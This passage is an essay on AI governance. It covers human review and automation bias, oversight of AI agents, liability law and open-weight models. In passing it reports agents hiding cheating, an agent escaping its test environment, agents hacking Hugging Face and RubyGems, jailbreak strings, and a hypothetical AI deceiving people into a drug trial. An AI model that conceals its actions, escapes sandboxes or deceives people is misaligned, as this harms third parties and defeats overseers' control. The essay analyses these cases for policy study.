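The main criticism of human review comes from the reliability camp. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. Policymakers who called for oversight rarely cited evidence that it works. Those who discussed the evidence usually expressed doubts, especially about people relying too much on an algorithm's advice. Green concludes from the research that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask.

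*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias leads people both to follow a machine's bad advice and to miss problems it did not flag. For example, a nurse might relax and miss a case of sepsis because Epic's sepsis alarm is silent.

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested how wrong suggestions affect radiologists' judgment. They had 27 radiologists each assess 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

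The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes a larger randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they already had a favourable view of AI. An employer can easily create that extra effort by asking reviewers to justify their decision whenever they disagree with the software, but not when they agree.

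Other evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks they knew little about and had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did a task from their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no reason to check the AI's answers properly.

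This is a fair but partial reply to Green. The radiologists in Dratsch's study were experts at a familiar task and still followed wrong suggestions, perhaps because no patient's health depended on their answers. A doctor at an insurance company has the expertise and decides about real patients, but may also have an employer who prefers quick refusals.

People can also be too ready to overrule a machine. In Bean and colleagues' trial, for example, some users left out a relevant condition that the chatbot had mentioned. A reviewer who wrongly overrules a system in this way adds an error that the system did not make.

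### Errors caught and errors added

The figures in this example are invented. A benefits agency uses software to make 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong. Reviewers look at all of them, catch 40% of the errors, and wrongly reverse 1% of the correct decisions. They fix 80 errors, which leaves 120, but they also introduce 98 new ones by reversing correct decisions. The agency ends up with 218 errors, 18 more than it would have had without the reviews.

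The reviewers add more errors than they remove because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. Review reduces the total number of errors only if the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch is more than 49 times the share of correct decisions they reverse. Reviewers who reverse 1% of correct decisions need to catch more than 49% of the errors, and reviewers who catch 40% of the errors must reverse fewer than about 0.8% of correct decisions.

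| Change to the example | Errors before review | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 80 | 98 | 218 |
| Reviewers catch 60% of errors | 200 | 120 | 98 | 178 |
| Reviewers wrongly reverse 0.5% | 200 | 80 | 49 | 169 |
| The software is worse | 500 | 200 | 95 | 395 |
| The software is better | 50 | 20 | about 100 | about 130 |
| Reviewers see only 1,000 suspicious cases, which contain half the errors | 200 | 40 | 9 | 169 |

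If reviewers' habits stay the same as software improves, review reduces total errors when the software is bad but increases them when it is good. If the software made only 50 errors, these reviewers would more than double the total. In practice, they might learn to trust better software and reverse its decisions less often, but they would then probably catch fewer of its remaining errors.

Counting every error equally can mislead. If reviewers looked only at refusals, correcting the 80 errors would get money to people who need it, while the 98 new errors would give money to people who do not qualify. Many voters would accept that exchange. SB 1120 reflects a similar choice, since it mainly addresses cases in which an insurer wrongly refuses a patient.

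Green's second objection applies best to the worse software in the table. Review removes 105 of its errors, and it still makes nearly twice as many as the original software makes with no review at all. An agency that would never let such a system decide alone may feel safe adopting it with a reviewer attached. Green argues that human oversight gives cover to faulty systems in this way, and lets agencies and sellers shift the blame to junior staff. (Who has to pay when a reviewer errs is a matter for liability law.)

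Green argues that an agency should not use a system that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, with or without a human reviewer. For any other system, the agency would have to publish its justification, including evidence that the planned human review works, and could not start using the system until the justification had passed a democratic review.

Rejecting a system can also leave people worse off. Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants do, so an agency that rejects an algorithm because nobody can oversee it may go back to a worse way of making the same decisions. Involving a person also has advantages that error counts don't measure. Someone who has lost her benefits can explain to a caseworker why the records are misleading, and the caseworker can respond to circumstances that the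 form's designers didn't foresee.

### Approving and stopping an AI agent's actions

Catastrophic-risk advocates want a person to approve a powerful AI agent's riskiest actions beforehand, such as moving money or changing a security setting, and to be able to stop the agent at any time. The stop button in Article 14 of the AI Act is a modest version of this idea, although the article does not cover frontier models as such. Shutdown orders and the AI Kill Switch Act are a separate question because they concern whole models.

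Wrongly blocking a harmless action may delay an AI agent by only a few minutes, so an overseer can tolerate many more false alarms than a benefits agency can, at least until people start to ignore them. Missing a dangerous action, however, may cause irreversible harm. If an overseer has a 40% chance of catching each dangerous action, independent of the others, the chance of catching five out of five is only about 1% (0.4⁵). Unlike faulty benefits software, an agent may also conceal what it is doing, as OpenAI's agents did when they tried to hide their cheating.

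A caseworker and an agent's overseer both have to notice a problem in time. The OpenAI model that posted its result on GitHub spent an hour getting out of its test environment, so someone watching it could in principle have stepped in. But if a company ran 1,000 agents that each took one action a minute, and checking an action took a minute, it would need 1,000 people checking without a break.

Software companies already have a version of this problem. A programmer normally submits a change to shared code as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before the change goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the developers' output within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer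 was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

The total number of pull requests tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. The company coped mostly by letting AI do the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
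|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. No law required these reviews. A company with a legal duty to review might have hired more reviewers, or it might have met the duty with more silent approvals.

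The code did not obviously get worse. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss many defects. They studied one firm, where developers chose how much to use AI. Perhaps human reviewers had never added much, or the AI reviewers replaced them well. Either explanation would reassure a catastrophic-risk advocate less than it would a reliability critic, because developers will not undo a change if they have not found the flaw deliberately hidden in it.

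Other studies suggest that the strain extends beyond this company. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which many AI-written pull requests received no review. It also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. Each change may therefore take more work to review as the number of changes rises. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up.

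### What might make review work

One response is to review fewer cases more carefully. In the invented example, reviewers who saw only the 1,000 most suspicious cases had ten times as long for each and brought the errors down to 169. Some programmers likewise want people to check only selected concerns and leave the rest to machines. A company could let an agent read files freely but require a person's approval before it sends money or changes its own permissions. This approach works only if someone can identify the cases that matter, and AI often does the selecting.

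A random sample is instead meant to measure how often the system is wrong. A sample of 500 of the agency's decisions should contain about 10 errors. Reviewers who catch 40% of errors would find only four and would also report some correct decisions as errors, so reviewers of a sample need enough time to get nearly every case right. Sampling would not satisfy anyone who thinks they have a right to a human decision in their own case. The agency could also offer a full review on request, although the people who most need one may not know they can ask.

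Legislators could also set a minimum time for each review. At ten minutes each, 10,000 reviews take about 1,670 hours, most of a year's work for one person. At the same rate, 300,000 of the refusals in the Cigna report would have taken 50,000 hours, or about 150 full-time doctors for two months, compared with 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. An insurer that had to pay for that time might refuse fewer claims. But a reviewer can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, also notes that earlier research disagrees about how time pressure affects automation bias. Reducing the load on reviewers' attention has better support. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when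 they have a lot to think about.

*Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely less on an AI if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. Explanations from the AI can make them rely on it more, unless the explanation makes the answer easy to check. An agency could easily require its staff to decide first, but they would then have to do the whole task themselves, so the software would save them less time.

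The most demanding reply is to require proof that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. An agency could give the same cases to people without the software, to the software alone, and to people using the software, then compare all three sets of answers with the correct ones. Green asks for something close to this. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. Routine review may therefore become harder to justify as systems improve, even though reliability critics have good reasons to want it today.

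If the software alone does best, an agency could drop routine review and spend the money on appeals. If people alone do best, it should not use the software. If the combination does best, the agency still has to check that reviewers stay alert after the test ends. Airports do this by projecting images of fake weapons onto luggage X-rays and counting how many the screeners spot. An agency could similarly slip known errors into its reviewers' files.

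An AI company could test its overseers by having an agent attempt forbidden actions in a sealed environment. As with red-teaming, the test would cover only the tricks its designers thought of.

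## Liability for harm

Under liability law, people who have suffered harm can make whoever caused it pay. The government does not need to list dangerous models or employ testers, because victims and their lawyers look for the failures and courts judge them one at a time. Companies that expect to pay for accidents also have a reason to prevent them. Lawyers distinguish several kinds of claim:

- **Negligence** is carelessness that causes harm. According to Keith's *Panel* (2026), a victim generally has to prove that the defendant had a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused an injury that the law recognises.
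- **Product liability** is the law on harm from defective products. The defect may lie in the design, in the manufacture of a single item, or in missing warnings.
- **Strict liability** means that a defendant must pay even after taking all reasonable care. Product liability is often strict, but many American courts require proof that a safer design was available, which brings back much of the argument about care.

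### Who pays for a wrong dose

Suppose a developer sells access to its language model. Another company uses the model to build a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and a clinic recommends the chatbot to its patients. A woman with rheumatoid arthritis asks how to take methotrexate, which patients with her condition take once a week. The chatbot tells her to take it every day. She does so for ten days and ends up in hospital.

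She must prove that she was injured and that the answer caused the injury, whoever she sues. Her chat history and blood tests would help. The defendants might point out that the label on the bottle said "once a week". In many American states, that would reduce her compensation but not necessarily end her claim.

| Defendant | What she must prove for negligence | What she must prove for strict product liability | Likely defence |
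|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | It took too little care, for example by ignoring tests in which the model confused daily and weekly doses | The model is a product and was defective when sold | A chatbot's answers are not a product, and the terms of service tell users not to rely on them |
| App maker | It sold a medicines app without properly testing the doses | The app is a product and was defective when sold | The error came from the developer's model |
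| Clinic | A competent clinic would have checked the app or warned her | Usually not available, because a clinic provides care and does not sell the app | It reasonably trusted the app maker |

Strict liability would help an injured person most when she sues the developer, because she can't see how it trained and tested the model. To prove negligence, she would need internal documents and expert witnesses, which are expensive.

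The companies may also have agreed among themselves who pays. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one large AI provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The patient never agreed to those terms, so they would not normally stop her from suing the provider. But the app maker might still have to pay in the end, even though it could not have corrected the model.

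### The EU's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in a data centre. Manufacturers are strictly liable for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data.

The patient would still have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Once she presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the company then has to rebut this. But in most cases a company can escape liability by proving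 that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of language models may often try this defence, since nobody fully understands how the models work.

It is also unclear whether bad advice is a defect. Under the directive's preamble, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product, although its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The app maker would cite that case. The patient could answer that a newspaper only prints its columnist's words, whereas the app itself produced the dosing advice.

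The directive does little for a job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring tool, because the rejection doesn't damage her health or property. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including some claims like hers. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. Such applicants must rely on national liability law and anti-discrimination law.

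### The chatbot cases in American courts

In the United States, courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product at all. One of the most important rulings came in May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida let most of a lawsuit against Character.AI proceed. The suit was brought by the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself after becoming attached to a character on the company's app. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed, and declined at that stage to hold that its output was protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle this case and several others on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether the chatbot was defective.

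OpenAI faces many more suits. The parents of Adam Raine, who killed himself at 16, sued in August 2025, claiming that ChatGPT was a defective product that had given their son instructions. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that he had misused the chatbot, since its terms forbid asking for advice about suicide. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used it in the very way OpenAI programmed it to act. If a court accepted OpenAI's argument, developers could easily avoid liability by forbidding in their terms whatever their products do badly.

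In April 2026 a federal judge allowed another suit to continue, brought by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge decided only whether the case could run alongside a state-court suit over the mother's death, not whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

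OpenAI disputes the basic legal theory too. In October it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable when criminals use factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and by 25 November OpenAI had again asked for dismissal (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). In suits over a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI denies that it has a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

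The closest real case to the wrong dose is that of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy who died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October for negligence, defective design and practising medicine without a licence. They allege that ChatGPT wrote a schedule cutting her seizure medicine from 400 milligrams a day to zero in about 25 days, and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. Her neurologist said that advising her to stop a drug that was working would have been malpractice, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. OpenAI says that the model involved is no longer available and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. No court has ruled on the claims.

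Her parents' lawyers argue, unusually, that a safer design was available. Under OpenAI's published rules for its models, users cannot override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice is less binding. The lawyers say OpenAI could have set the same firm limit on prescriptions (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*). Causation may be harder to prove, because people with epilepsy who take their medicine can also die suddenly. But a test after her death found a drug level about a fifth of the usual minimum.

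### Bills on products and agents

Congress could settle whether AI is a product by passing the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill classes AI systems as products and would let victims sue in federal court. Our patient could argue that the developer was careless in its design or its warnings, that the product did not meet an explicit promise, or that it was unreasonably dangerous. If the product was unreasonably dangerous, the developer would be strictly liable, even if it had "exercised all possible care". To prove careless design, she would normally have to identify a reasonable alternative, such as checking each dose against a pharmacy database.

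The app maker would probably count as a developer too. The clinic could usually leave the case as long as the developer was in court and able to pay, unless the clinic had substantially modified the app or intentionally misused it. The bill covers more kinds of harm than the European directive because it includes financial and reputational injury. It also forbids contracts from unreasonably limiting a developer's liability, which might rule out the "solely responsible" clause.

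States may act first. A New Jersey bill, A5607, would treat chatbots as products and hold their providers strictly liable. According to The Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026), the bill's definition of a provider could include businesses that merely put someone else's chatbot on their website, so the clinic might be liable if it offered the chatbot on its own site. The bill has not passed either house.

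Product liability is a more awkward fit when an AI agent harms someone who never used it, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 1 October 2026 Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which extends an existing federal law against hacking. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes two rules:

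- An operator is liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking.
- A developer is liable, in criminal as well as civil cases, if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

OpenAI built and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Under this bill, a court would probably have focused mainly on whether OpenAI had isolated and monitored them well enough.

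A week later Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Crowell & Moring group it with Hawley and Murphy's bill as a response to hacking, so neither seems likely to help the patient with the wrong dose.

The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). At a congressional panel that Keith covered, lawyers and technologists expected that existing law would be especially hard to apply when several parties have modified an open model, or when nobody intended what the agent did. If Congress passes neither new rules nor a liability law, companies may face less pressure than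 the White House's position suggests.

### Why reliability critics favour lawsuits

A few weeks after his Senate testimony in 2023, Gary Marcus called for "strong liability laws" that would make big technology companies responsible when their products cause harm. In the same essay, he wanted liability in addition to approval before large releases and independent audits afterwards. The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* makes a similar case for liability, using everyday failures such as wrong medical, legal or financial advice.

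These harms suit the courts because they are frequent, often traceable, and small enough for a company to pay for. Suppose the chatbot that gives wrong doses kills 200 people a year and courts award each family $5 million. The developer owes $1 billion a year, which a firm worth $50 billion can pay. It would save money by preventing the deaths for anything less than $1 billion a year. Frequent claims also give insurers the data to set premiums. Courts can award damages without anyone having predicted the failure or decided how much computing makes a model dangerous.

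Lawsuits work less well for some failures that worry the same critics. If Epic's sepsis alarm fails to go off and a patient dies, the family has to show that an alarm would have saved someone who was already very ill. A rejected job applicant may not know that software was involved. Many other losses are too small to justify hiring a lawyer, although class actions and public officials can combine them. In October 2026, for example, eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). But money paid years later does not restore health, so a reliability critic still has reason to want a triage tool tested before a hospital buys it.

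### When the damage exceeds the company's value

Suppose a firm worth $50 billion is about to release a model with a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the damage:

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

But the firm can't pay more than it is worth, so the most it can expect to lose is:

0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million

The expected harm is the same as one year of wrong doses, yet the firm bears only a twentieth of it. If a safeguard that removed the risk cost $200 million, society would be $800 million better off on average, but a firm that considered only lawsuits would be $150 million worse off and so would not buy it. Larger companies have more to lose, but a catastrophe caused by a company's own model could also wipe out much of its value.

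Catastrophic-risk advocates have other reasons to think liability is insufficient, including that nobody could sue after human extinction. In the hypothetical blackout, the developer would argue that the attacker was to blame, much as OpenAI does in the Florida shooting cases. Much of the damage would be lost business, and American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses from negligence. The AI LEAD Act might help with both problems, since it covers foreseeable misuse and financial injury.

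Victims must also know whom to sue. In May 2026, someone used hundreds of packages to attack RubyGems, a registry where programmers share software. According to Dickinson Wright, independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI has said it is investigating. At a Senate hearing in September, Chris Painter of METR asked for more public reporting of such incidents, while Hawley pressed for liability (Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (2026)). More reporting would make Hawley's plan work better by helping victims identify who was responsible.

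### Weil's proposal

In "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that courts should award punitive damages, on top of the victim's compensation, when a company's AI causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse. The company would then pay before a catastrophe, since it might be unable to pay after one. Weil would also make developers of advanced AI strictly liable and require them to carry insurance.

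One of his examples is an AI system that struggles to recruit people for a drug trial and so deceives or coerces them into joining. The participants become ill, and the company can compensate them. But the company also risked that a system willing to deceive people would do something far worse, and ordinary compensation does not cover that risk.

In the example above, ordinary liability leaves $950 million of the expected loss uncovered. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model's flaw first causes a small accident. A court could then add this amount to the damages:

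$950 million ÷ 0.1 = $9.5 billion

The firm has a one in ten chance of owing $9.5 billion, so its expected payment rises by $950 million, and the $200 million safeguard becomes well worth its cost. The extra damages should be large only if the small accident and the catastrophe have a common cause. A chatbot confusing two doses out of ignorance is probably weak evidence of catastrophic risk, but an agent hiding its actions may be strong evidence.

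Several objections seem strong:

- **Constitutional limits.** The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and that juries may not use them to punish harm to people outside the case. If the small accident did $10 million of damage, Weil's award would be 950 times that. Most states also require malice or recklessness. Legislators could change that requirement, but they could not override the Supreme Court's limits.
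- **Guesswork.** The court has to estimate the chance of a disaster that has not happened. If it settles on 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the award falls from $9.5 billion to $950 million.
- **No warning.** If the chance of a small accident is below about 2%, the award exceeds the firm's entire value. An AI that behaves well until it can do enormous damage would cause no small accident at all.

Mandatory insurance partly answers the last objection, because the firm pays premiums whether or not it has an accident. A firm that had to carry $500 billion of cover would pay a premium of at least $500 million, ten times its expected loss without insurance. But nobody sells cover on that scale, and in late 2025 some insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

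The panel that Keith reports on discussed copying the Price-Anderson Act, under which American nuclear operators buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Their liability is capped at the total from both, about $16 billion, which would cover less than 2% of $1 trillion in damage.

Supporters of Weil's plan could reply that a developer should not release a model that nobody will insure. Mandatory insurance would then work much like a licence, except that insurers instead of officials would decide which models could be released. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to licensing would also apply to mandatory insurance, because the largest companies could most easily afford the premiums.

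### Shields for audited firms

Some people would instead offer companies that accept safety rules a safe harbour, which limits their liability. A catastrophic-risk advocate could see this as a good bargain, because a company might agree to a demanding audit if passing it brought protection from lawsuits. However, a reliability critic might lose the right to sue over wrong doses because the developer had passed a test about biological weapons.

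The first version of SB 813, a California bill from 2025, came close to that bargain. Private bodies approved by the state would have certified AI models, and certified developers would have had a defence against suits for personal injury and property damage. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked in the Trump White House, has defended a narrower exchange, in which certified developers would get protection when their customers misuse a model. He thinks judges and juries would produce unpredictable rules by deciding case by case. However, certifiers that compete for developers' business would have a reason to be lenient.

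Other proposals would require only disclosure. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from liability if they publish a description of the model and its main design specifications, but only when licensed professionals use the product (PYMNTS). The professionals would stay liable for their own errors (The Independent). If the clinic's doctor had copied the methotrexate dose from the chatbot, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer. The developer would not be protected if a patient used the app at home. Protecting the developer makes some sense when the doctor can easily check the answer, but a doctor who relies on software to read scans may have no practical way to do so.

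SB 3444, a 2026 Illinois bill, would shield frontier developers from liability for the largest disasters if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The bill is hard to defend on either the reliability critics' or the catastrophic-risk advocates' view, because it would protect developers in the cases where they already bear too little of the risk.

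Under the AI LEAD Act, a product that breaks an applicable safety rule counts as defective with respect to the risks the rule addresses. A court may consider a company's compliance in its favour, but compliance does not bar a suit. The bill's supporters include the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents families suing OpenAI, and Encode AI, which co-sponsored California's SB 1047 (RiverBender's *Durbin, Hawley, Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*). Adam Billen of Encode AI called the legal shield that Congress gave social media companies "a critical mistake".

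In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that patients generally cannot sue under state law over the design of a medical device that has passed the FDA's full premarket approval. In 1996 it had allowed such suits over devices with 510(k) clearance, because that route does not include a full safety review. By the same reasoning, a developer that proved its app gave safe doses might deserve some protection against a suit over a dose. An audit of whether the app could aid cyberattacks or biological weapons would not protect the developer from that suit, because the auditor never checked the doses.

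## Open-weight models

Most of the rules described so far depend on a company that controls the model. A court can make that company pay, and an official can order it to change the model or switch it off. When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download its trained parameters, or weights, and run them without the developer's help, so the developer controls only its own copy.

### What a regulator loses

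A developer can take down a model's download page, but people who already have the files can keep them and pass them on, as they did with Meta's LLaMA in 2023.

Users can also remove the safeguards. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues report in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that deleting one line of code switches off the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Refusals trained into a model are harder to remove, but users can often undo them with some further training.

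The developer cannot see what people do with the model either. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that some cloud services specialise in running particular models for customers, so they know which models are in use and could help monitor for misuse. This gives a regulator some control over ordinary users, but an attacker can run the model on private machines instead.

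Victims may also have no seller to sue. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its own product is still liable for defects, so the patient who got the wrong dose could sue the app maker but not a volunteer group that published the model. Victims of the hypothetical blackout might be able to sue only the attacker.

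### What users gain

A hospital may want an open-weight model because it can keep using the version it has tested for as long as it likes, whereas the developer of a closed chatbot can update or withdraw a tested version. The hospital can also run an open-weight model on its own computers, so that patients' records stay on site. But it then takes on much of a supplier's work, including finding and fixing faults, and a model that isn't updated can become outdated, as Epic's first sepsis model did.

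Outsiders can test an open model without asking the developer for access. They can also study its weights, which some safety research requires. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that weights alone are not always enough. For example, researchers who cannot see the training data may not know whether it included their test questions.

Any company with enough servers can offer an open model to customers, and this competition pushes prices down towards the cost of computing. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the cost of one long simulated cyberattack at advertised prices. A run cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheapest model did not get as far in the attack. Low prices help schools and small firms, as well as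 attackers who want to try many times.

### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors, who include employees of Meta and Hugging Face, argue that a regulator should look at an open model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of closed models and older tools. They propose a six-step analysis.

In spear-phishing, for example, a scammer sends a message tailored to one person, often posing as someone that person trusts. Suppose a gang wants office workers to pay fake invoices. The figures below are invented.

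1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and with what resources. Here, a small gang uses an open model to read workers' public profiles and write each of them a personal email.
2. Estimate the existing risk. Without AI, the gang sends 10,000 standard emails. Spam filters let 500 through, and 1% of those succeed, so the gang collects five payments.
3. List the existing defences. Email filters block many phishing messages regardless of whether a person or a model wrote them, and some firms train their staff to spot the rest.
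4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. If 3% of the tailored emails that get through succeed, the gang collects 15 payments, ten more than before. But a closed chatbot might write the same emails, because a polite request to pay an invoice does not look criminal. Compared with that chatbot, the open model may add nothing.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk. If firms telephone suppliers before paying into a new account, and this stops 80% of the remaining fraud, the gang collects three payments, fewer than it did without AI.
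6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The example assumes that the gang sends no more emails than before. If AI lets it send 100,000, it collects 30 payments despite the telephone calls.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. In one of the six, a 2023 study of spear-phishing, Julian Hazell used OpenAI's closed models to write emails addressed to more than 600 British members of parliament. Kapoor and colleagues judged that the study did not cover existing defences, evidence of marginal risk or its own uncertainties. They add that an incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it does not establish on its own that open models increase it.

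The framework can also count against openness. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, which already cause harm, though not on a catastrophic scale. A user can train an open image generator to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop, whereas the developer of a closed generator can block such requests.

In early 2024, they judged the marginal risk from finding software flaws to be low, but they assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not greatly favour attackers. Those assumptions need rechecking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study of GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox's security fixes before the fixes reach users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox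 releases for about $1,000 each. Researchers did this, but a criminal could download the same model.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no way to weigh benefits against risks and that it leaves out dangers nobody has thought of. They also set aside loss of control as speculative, so the framework offers little to someone who mainly fears that.

### The case for holding some models back

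Seger and her 21 co-authors accept that open-source software has done a great deal of good and that openly releasing AI had been mostly beneficial up to 2023. They object to openly releasing some of the more capable models they expected soon.

Openness usually helps defend ordinary software, because someone who finds a flaw can report it, a programmer can fix it, and users can install the fix. Seger and colleagues doubt that this works as well for AI models. Flaws in a model are harder to find and repair, and a malicious user has no reason to install a safer version. Openly releasing one model can also weaken the safeguards on other companies' models. Researchers used open models to find strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

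Seger and colleagues suggest alternatives such as releasing a model in stages or giving approved researchers special access. They want some models held back "at least initially", until society has better defences. These alternatives would allow much outside testing, but the developer or an official would still decide who gets access, and a hospital would not get its own copy.

Small marginal risks can also add up. Suppose each new open model makes a certain attack 10% more likely to succeed than it was with the best existing tools. Every developer can truthfully say its model adds little, but each model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so after 12 releases the attack is about three times as likely to succeed (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also uses marginal risk, but warns that a comparison on the day of release does not show how much harm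 a model could do later, for instance after users have trained it further. It recommends agreeing in advance on what would trigger a new evaluation.

A regulator could avoid the moving baseline by comparing every model with the tools of a fixed year, such as 2023. Still, if a rival is about to release a similar model, a developer may be right that holding back its own would change little. Marginal risk is a sensible guide for that developer's decision, but a legislator who sets rules for all developers should care more about total risk.

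### Disagreement on both sides

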